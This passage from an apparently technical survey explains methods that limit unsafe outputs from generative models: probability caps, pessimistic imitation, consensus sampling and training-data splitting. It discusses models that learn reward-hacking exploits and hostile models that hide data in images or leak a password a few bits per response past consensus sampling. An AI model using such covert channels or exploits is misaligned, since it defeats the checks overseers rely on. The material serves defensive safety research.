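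A cap can recover some of those answers. A policy can keep every probability within M times the lowest probabilities whenever M times their total is at least 1, which here requires M to be at least 3.3. With M = 10, the system can always answer, and the exploit's probability is at most 1%.

#### Pessimistic imitation

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies the same idea to a Bayesian imitator. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The leftover probability is the chance that it asks the demonstrator for help.

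The imitator ranks models by their current weight and keeps a model in the plausible set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the starting weight of the true model, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, so M₁ is 1, and any cap or KL budget relative to the imitator also applies relative to the demonstrator.

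This removes the problem in Theorem 1. The programs that switch to a new policy after an unprecedented event may still be in the set, but the demonstrator is in it too. If the programs disagree about what to do next, the lowest probabilities they give each action add up to very little, so the imitator asks for help.

The main drawback is that people must spend time answering the agent's requests for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that these requests become rarer, in the sense that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum over all time, but the total number of requests can still be unlimited. For example, a request probability of t^−0.4 at decision t would satisfy this condition. After a million decisions, the probability would have fallen to 0.4%, but the agent would have asked for help about 6,600 times.

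The method also assumes that the true model is among the candidates, and nobody has found a practical way to run it. An ensemble of neural networks is the obvious approximation. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. If every network makes the same mistake, the lowest probability among them is wrong too. Cohen and colleagues also accept that a model held this close to human behavior may lose some superhuman performance.

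#### Consensus sampling

A developer who assumes that at least s of k models are safe can decline less often. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes the following procedure.

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw a response from it.
2. Accept the response with a probability equal to the average of its s lowest probabilities divided by its average over all k models.
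3. If it is rejected, try again, up to R times in total, and then decline to answer.

In each round, the chance of returning a response y is the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it. That can't exceed y's average probability under the s safe models, whichever they are. Over R rounds, the probability of returning y is therefore at most R times that average. This is a likelihood-ratio cap of M = R, where the reference is the average of the safe models, even though the developer can't identify them. The cap covers any set of unsafe responses without anyone having to specify which ones are unsafe. It doesn't cover societal harms or harms that arise only over several interactions.

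In the example, with s = 2 and R = 5, the system declines 1% of the time and returns the exploit 0.16% of the time. The guaranteed limit is 0.5%.

However, the safe models have to overlap, meaning they give similar probabilities to the same responses. Kalai and colleagues show that with three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the chance of declining to answer after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. Reducing that chance to 1% could take 44 rounds, which loosens the cap to 44.

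Two safe models can have almost no overlap on long responses. Suppose they differ slightly at each of 1,000 independent tokens, so that the sum of √(q₁q₂) over the possible next tokens is 0.99 at each one. Their overlap on whole responses is then at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. A third, hostile model could make the system reject all but about one draw in 46,000.

This problem didn't arise in the image experiment on consensus sampling, because the two safe sources used the same image generator and so overlapped completely. A third source hid a credit card number in its images. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number, and the share of prompts it declined fell from 37% with R = 1 to zero with R = 4.

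*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that declines less often. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it flips a coin and may return one of the rejected responses. This variant loses Kalai and colleagues' guarantee. In the example with R = 1, it would return the exploit about 12% of the time, compared with the original limit of 0.1%.

Consensus sampling also needs models that fail in different ways. Models trained on the same flawed reward would probably all learn the same exploit, so the method seems better suited to building a reference before reward training than to repairing several hacked models afterward.

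#### Splitting the training data

Vyas and colleagues use the lowest probability to achieve near access-freeness. This is their name for the cap, described earlier, on the likelihood ratio to a model trained without a given copyrighted work. They split the training data into two parts so that each work appears in only one, and train a model on each part. For any given work, one of the two models was therefore trained without it.

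The combined model gives each response the lower of its probabilities under the two models, divided by the sum of these lower probabilities, which is the overlap. Its likelihood ratio to either model is therefore at most one over the overlap. Suppose each model has memorized a different work, which it recites half the time, and the two models otherwise behave the same. The overlap is 0.5 and the cap is 2, but the combined model never recites either work, because each has zero probability under one of the models.

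The same split could protect a base model from contaminated fine-tuning data. If all the cheating examples came from one source, a developer could keep that source in one part, and the model trained on the other part would not learn from them. This wouldn't work if cheating examples were scattered through both parts, or if the model could find the exploit without any examples.

Each model learns from only half the data, and computing the combined distribution exactly is impractical for long texts. Vyas and colleagues therefore also describe a method that samples from a model trained on all the data and rejects responses whose likelihood ratio to either of the two models is too high. This is a form of the clipping described earlier, so the cap on the ratio is again the threshold divided by the acceptance rate. Setting the threshold at the median ratio accepts half the responses, which makes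 the cap twice the threshold.

These guarantees apply to one response at a time. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* proves that a model can meet the copyright condition and still enable verbatim copying, and it notes that the condition guarantees nothing across many prompts. Under consensus sampling, a hostile model can pass at most log₂(R + 1) bits of information through each response. When R = 3, that is 2 bits, so 50 responses would be enough to leak a 100-bit password.
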